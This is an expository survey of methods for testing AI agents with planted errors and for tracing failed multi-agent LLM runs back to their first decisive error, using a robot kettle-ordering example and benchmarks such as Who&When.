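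An agent's chance of catching an error depends on the circumstances as well as the error's content. A robot usually misreads a sign because its view is poor, and the same poor view makes a second look less useful. If researchers plant a false street name while the sign is in plain sight, the agent has a better chance than usual of catching it. A fairer test would also hide part of the sign in both runs of the pair, so that they differ only in the reported location.

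### Where to plant it

The same false location can enter at several points, and each tests a different part of the agent:

| Where the error enters | What the agent believes | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The image of the street sign | It is on 11th Street | Another sign or a satellite position |
| The vision model's reading | It is on 11th Street | A second look at the same sign |
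| The agent's notes | It is on 11th Street | The sign, or the agent's earlier observations |
| The order, after the agent has filled it in | It is on 14th Street | The order confirmation |

The last row corresponds to Gurram's experiment, which measures whether an agent reads its confirmations but not whether a false belief about the street spreads. Changing the sign's image tests the whole path, but the vision model may misread the altered sign too, and then the planted error never reaches the agent. Researchers would need to log the location the agent recorded and the branch it ordered from. If most of the 55 false completions didn't involve the planted branch, the edit must have disrupted the agent in some other way.

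The meaning of a result also depends on when the agent can discover the error. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that later tool calls may reveal the true state before the error has affected the run, only afterwards, or never. If the robot passes a clear sign for 14th Street before paying and still orders from 11th Street, it has missed a chance to correct itself. If it sees the sign only after paying, it can still cancel the order or report the problem. If no later observation could reveal the error, a false completion is little evidence of how well the agent checks its work, and the remedy is to give the agent another source of information. The 100 scenes should therefore include all three situations, with separate results for each.

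Researchers can also vary the distance between the error and its first use. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* measures this distance as the number of links between the error and the first step that relies on the false information. An agent that orders immediately has little time to notice the mistake. One that walks for ten more steps may see more signs of it, or may come to rely on its notes, like the models with wrong totals in their history.

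### How many pairs are enough

One hundred pairs are more than enough to detect a 50-point effect, but not a small one. Suppose a better agent gains a false completion in 10 of the 100 pairs and loses a false completion in 5 others. The estimated effect is five points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. Researchers would need about 470 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, assuming the same proportion of pairs changed.

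Repeating a few scenes many times would be a poor substitute for testing many different scenes, because an agent may handle one unusual street corner the same way every time. Pairs in which both runs have the true location would be useful for measuring how often results differ without a planted error. In Gurram's tests, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks, even at the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable.

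Real robots add variation, since nobody can restore a street or a kitchen to exactly the same state. Researchers could run most of the pairs in simulation and use a smaller number of real trials to check whether the effect is similar. The test would still cover only the errors that someone thought to plant. To find the others, researchers have to start with runs that failed without a planted error and trace each failure back to its source.

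## Tracing a failed run to its first decisive error

Failure attribution starts with a run that has already failed and looks for the step that decided the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that most later work uses. Take a failed run, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the run continue from there. If the new run succeeds, the error at step *t* was decisive. Several steps can pass this test, so the target is the earliest:

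decisive step = min { *t* : correcting step *t* turns failure into success }

Suppose the shopping robot takes a wrong turn on its way to the hardware store, notices and turns back. It then misreads 14th Street as 11th and orders the kettle from the 11th Street branch. The wrong turn is the first error, but the run would still fail without it. Correcting either the misreading or the order would rescue the run, so the misreading, which came earlier, is the decisive error. The first visible symptom appears only when the user finds no kettle at the nearest store.

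*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real log in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. At step 12, one agent retrieved a ranking table. At step 16, another agent used the table but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just below it. Step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. The table was right and step 19 only repeated the comparison, so the decisive error was at step 16. If the table had omitted *Demon Slayer*, the same wrong answer could have begun at step 12.

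### The Who&When dataset

The example comes from Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released with their definition. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, on questions that mostly require finding information. Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, produced 58 of the runs, and teams assembled by software produced the other 126. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the runs, or nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels before discussing them.

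Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the decisive steps. It named the responsible agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, averaging 53.5%. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake worked best for naming the step, but accuracy still averaged only 14.2%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

### Following information through the log

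Those early methods treated a log as a plain sequence of messages. Several 2026 methods first work out which earlier results each step used.

DeFA links each step to the earlier content it used, picks out steps that may have broken a task requirement, and traces where their information came from and what later steps did with it. A language model then chooses the decisive error. When Deng and colleagues hid only the links showing how errors spread and kept the candidate steps and evidence the same, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

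*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which separates local errors from inherited ones. An error is local if the step received valid information and produced a wrong result. If an earlier error explains the result, CHIEF traces the data back to the step where it first went wrong. It excludes errors the agents later corrected. In the kettle run, the order for the 11th Street branch would be an inherited error, because it matched the location in the agent's notes.

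*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that works backward from the final symptom and separately searches for loops, in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress. EMFA selects up to four candidate steps, and a model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Without the search for loops, accuracy on the automatically assembled teams fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Loops would probably matter for robots too, since most failures in ROSWORLD were stalls.

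*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attribution accuracy tends to fall as logs grow, and suggests that irrelevant detail hides the useful evidence. To shorten the logs, its method, DUO-TRACE, learns what successful runs look like, scores each step of a failed run by how unusual it is, and passes the most unusual fifth, along with neighboring steps, to another attribution method.

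The table gives the share of Who&When runs in which each method identified the exact step of the decisive error. The figures for 2025, CHIEF and EMFA are for models that weren't given the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Hand-designed system, 58 runs | Assembled teams, 126 runs | All 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| One step at a time (2025) | 8.8% | 15.3% | 13.2% |
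| CHIEF | 29.3% | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| EMFA | 32.8% | 50.0% | 44.6% |
| DUO-TRACE with its best partner method | 31.0% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
| DeFA | not reported | not reported | 52.7% |

The methods used different language models, so the table doesn't show which idea is best. On the hand-designed system, CHIEF, DUO-TRACE and EMFA differ by only one or two runs out of 58. Random guessing does fairly well on the assembled teams because those logs have at most ten steps.

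Long logs remain difficult. DeFA's accuracy was 45.8% on runs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130. On the hand-designed system, DUO-TRACE placed the labeled step in its top fifth in 53 of 58 runs, but the best partner method chose that step in only 18. In at least 35 runs, therefore, the labeled step was among the candidates and the model chose another, so better filtering alone wouldn't solve the problem.

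### Doubts about the labels

Some of those wrong choices may be due to how the runs were labeled. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude reread 88 of the runs without seeing the human labels and find the earliest error that led to the failure. Its choice matched the labeled step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When its choice came earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labeled step only acted on it. Claude was answering a slightly different question from the human experts, and the researchers checked only the 11 later choices by hand.

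A text search of the logs showed that in 26 of the 58 runs from the hand-designed system, a content filter at the model's provider blocked a request from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. That agent may well have made a serious mistake, but correcting it would have saved the run only if the new run also avoided the filter.

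A method can also score well because of where the labels fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of retail tasks, always choosing the last step is correct 96% of the time. Many of the failures in this set are omissions, which are labeled at the step where the agent gave up. GPT-4o did worse than this rule because it tended to choose an earlier cause.

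Who&When Pro avoids much of the disagreement over labels by using planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), each of Who&When Pro's 12,326 failed runs began as a successful one and was kept only if a single planted error made it fail. On 300 of the dataset's text runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time. The same language model found it 69.7% of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with 17.9% on the original Who&When dataset. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so 80% is probably too optimistic for ordinary failures.

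### Imagining a correction and running it

EMFA doesn't run the experiment described in the definition of a decisive error. Instead, it uses a model to predict the result from the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about what caused a failure needs either a rerun from the point in question or a method validated by such reruns.

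Reruns are difficult even in software. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies always matched one another, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem. The saved states omitted the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference.

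One successful rerun is also weak evidence if the agent's behavior varies. If an agent succeeds in 60% of reruns with a correction and 40% without it, the correction raises the chance of success by only 20 percentage points. As in matched runs with planted errors, researchers need reruns both with and without the correction.

The rerun must also start early enough. If researchers correct the kettle agent's notes after it has paid, the order for 11th Street still exists, so they would be testing whether the agent can cancel an order, not whether the misread sign caused the failure.

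### Checking each stage of a web agent

Developers can sometimes narrow the search by scoring the stages within each action. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja et al., 2025) does this for SeeAct, an agent that plans an action, matches the plan to an element on the page, and chooses among the proposals from different sections of the page. On 490 recorded actions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.2% at planning, 62.9% at matching and 48.8% at the final choice. SeeAct originally took the first workable proposal. Having a model compare the proposals raised accuracy at the final choice to 54.3%.

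The stage scores also showed that improving one stage could hurt another. Giving GPT-4o a lettered list of page elements raised its matching accuracy to 69.6%, but accuracy with the original selection rule fell to 31.8%. Models using the list tended to propose an action in nearly every section of the page, even where none was needed, which made the final choice harder.

This kind of test locates a weakness within one action. It doesn't show how a wrong click affects the next page, because each recorded action starts from the correct page.

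### When part of the run is physical

In the kettle run, a text log would contain the line "sign reads 11th Street", followed by an order for 11th Street and a matching confirmation, with each step consistent with the one before. CHIEF's test for local errors would need the photograph of the sign, because the text records only the agent's reading of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 72% of the failed Who&When runs they examined contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, although the agents rarely acted on it. A robot that never checks the sign again may leave no such evidence.

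In a simulator, software can compare the agent's account with the scene. *HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests whether models can control a simulated human body, labels a failure "target in view but not seen" if the target filled at least 100 pixels of the agent's view but the model never mentioned it. *RoboQuest* (2026) records the simulator's state 20 times a second, along with the camera images the model received. When an agent fails to notice an error, RoboQuest classes the failure as a wrong decision if the agent had observed the deciding evidence and as missing evidence if it hadn't. The distinction affects the remedy, because a robot that misreads a clear sign needs better vision, but if a tree blocks the sign, the robot needs to move.

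People can apply such categories fairly consistently if they have the same records. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers independently classified 30 failed robot runs using video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of each object. Their majority label matched the original label in 27 runs, but the reviewers were naming a type of failure, which is easier than finding the exact step.

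Researchers can sometimes rerun the digital part of a task, even though they can't reset a real street. They could replace "11th Street" with "14th Street" in the agent's notes and let it continue on a copy of the store's website. If it then ordered correctly, that would be good evidence that the wrong location decided the outcome. They could also show the saved photograph to the vision model many times to see how often it misreads the sign. The rerun works only if the later steps are digital. If the robot had to walk somewhere else before ordering, researchers would need a simulator or new trials on a similar street, and neither would reproduce the original run exactly.

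A run can also contain two errors that are each enough to cause failure. Suppose the robot misreads the sign and, for an unrelated reason, orders the wrong kettle. If the rest of the run stays the same, correcting either mistake alone does not prevent the failure, so neither is decisive. Zhang and colleagues' definition partly avoids this by allowing later actions to be corrected too, which would make the misread sign decisive. But a developer who fixed only the sign reading would still get the wrong kettle. This problem may be common, since Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of 95 failed runs.

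RoboQuest traces each unmet requirement separately, which would attribute the wrong branch to the sign and the wrong kettle to the order. Tracing them separately doesn't help when two errors affect the same requirement, for instance if the website also switched the pickup branch at checkout. Researchers would then have to correct each error alone and both together, as Nushi and colleagues did with the stages of their captioning program.

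### What to record

All of these checks depend on what the robot and its software saved at the time:

| Record | What it could show in the kettle run |
|---|---|
| Raw images, and which of them the model received | Whether the sign was legible |
| The robot's estimated positions and movements, with times | Where its software placed it when it read the sign |
| Device events, including commands and replies | Which branch the website received, and when the order became final |
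| The source of each value passed between steps | That "11th Street" came from one image, with 14th Street a close second |
| An independent record of the physical state | Where the robot really was |
| Model version, settings and other software state | How to rerun the digital part |

Timestamps need to come from a shared clock so that researchers can match a movement to its digital effect. ROSWORLD's linked records of contacts and keystrokes allow this. The independent record must come from a source that doesn't share the robot's fault, such as a satellite position or a camera on the building. Raw data can be useful long after a run. Leeman and colleagues could challenge the A-Lab's identifications because the original article included graphs of the X-ray patterns as well as the list of compounds.

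Recording the source of each value could also prevent some failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged it the most direct safeguard in 20 of their 95 runs, mostly runs where an agent had invented a fact or a result. A rule against storing any claim without a source would have rejected many of these inventions.

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave agents different kinds of feedback on failed robot programs. Records of what changed during each skill, such as a grasp, helped the agents trace failures to earlier decisions. More detailed records of the robot's motion weren't always more useful, because they left out decisions about perception, which involve no movement.

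Even a good record may not show why a run failed. *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of agents on geographic tasks, keeps an archive of how the world looked at the time of each run. When the evidence can't establish a cause, its attribution model records the cause as an uncertain hypothesis and lists the missing evidence. For the kettle run, the missing evidence could be a single photograph of the sign without the tree in front of it.
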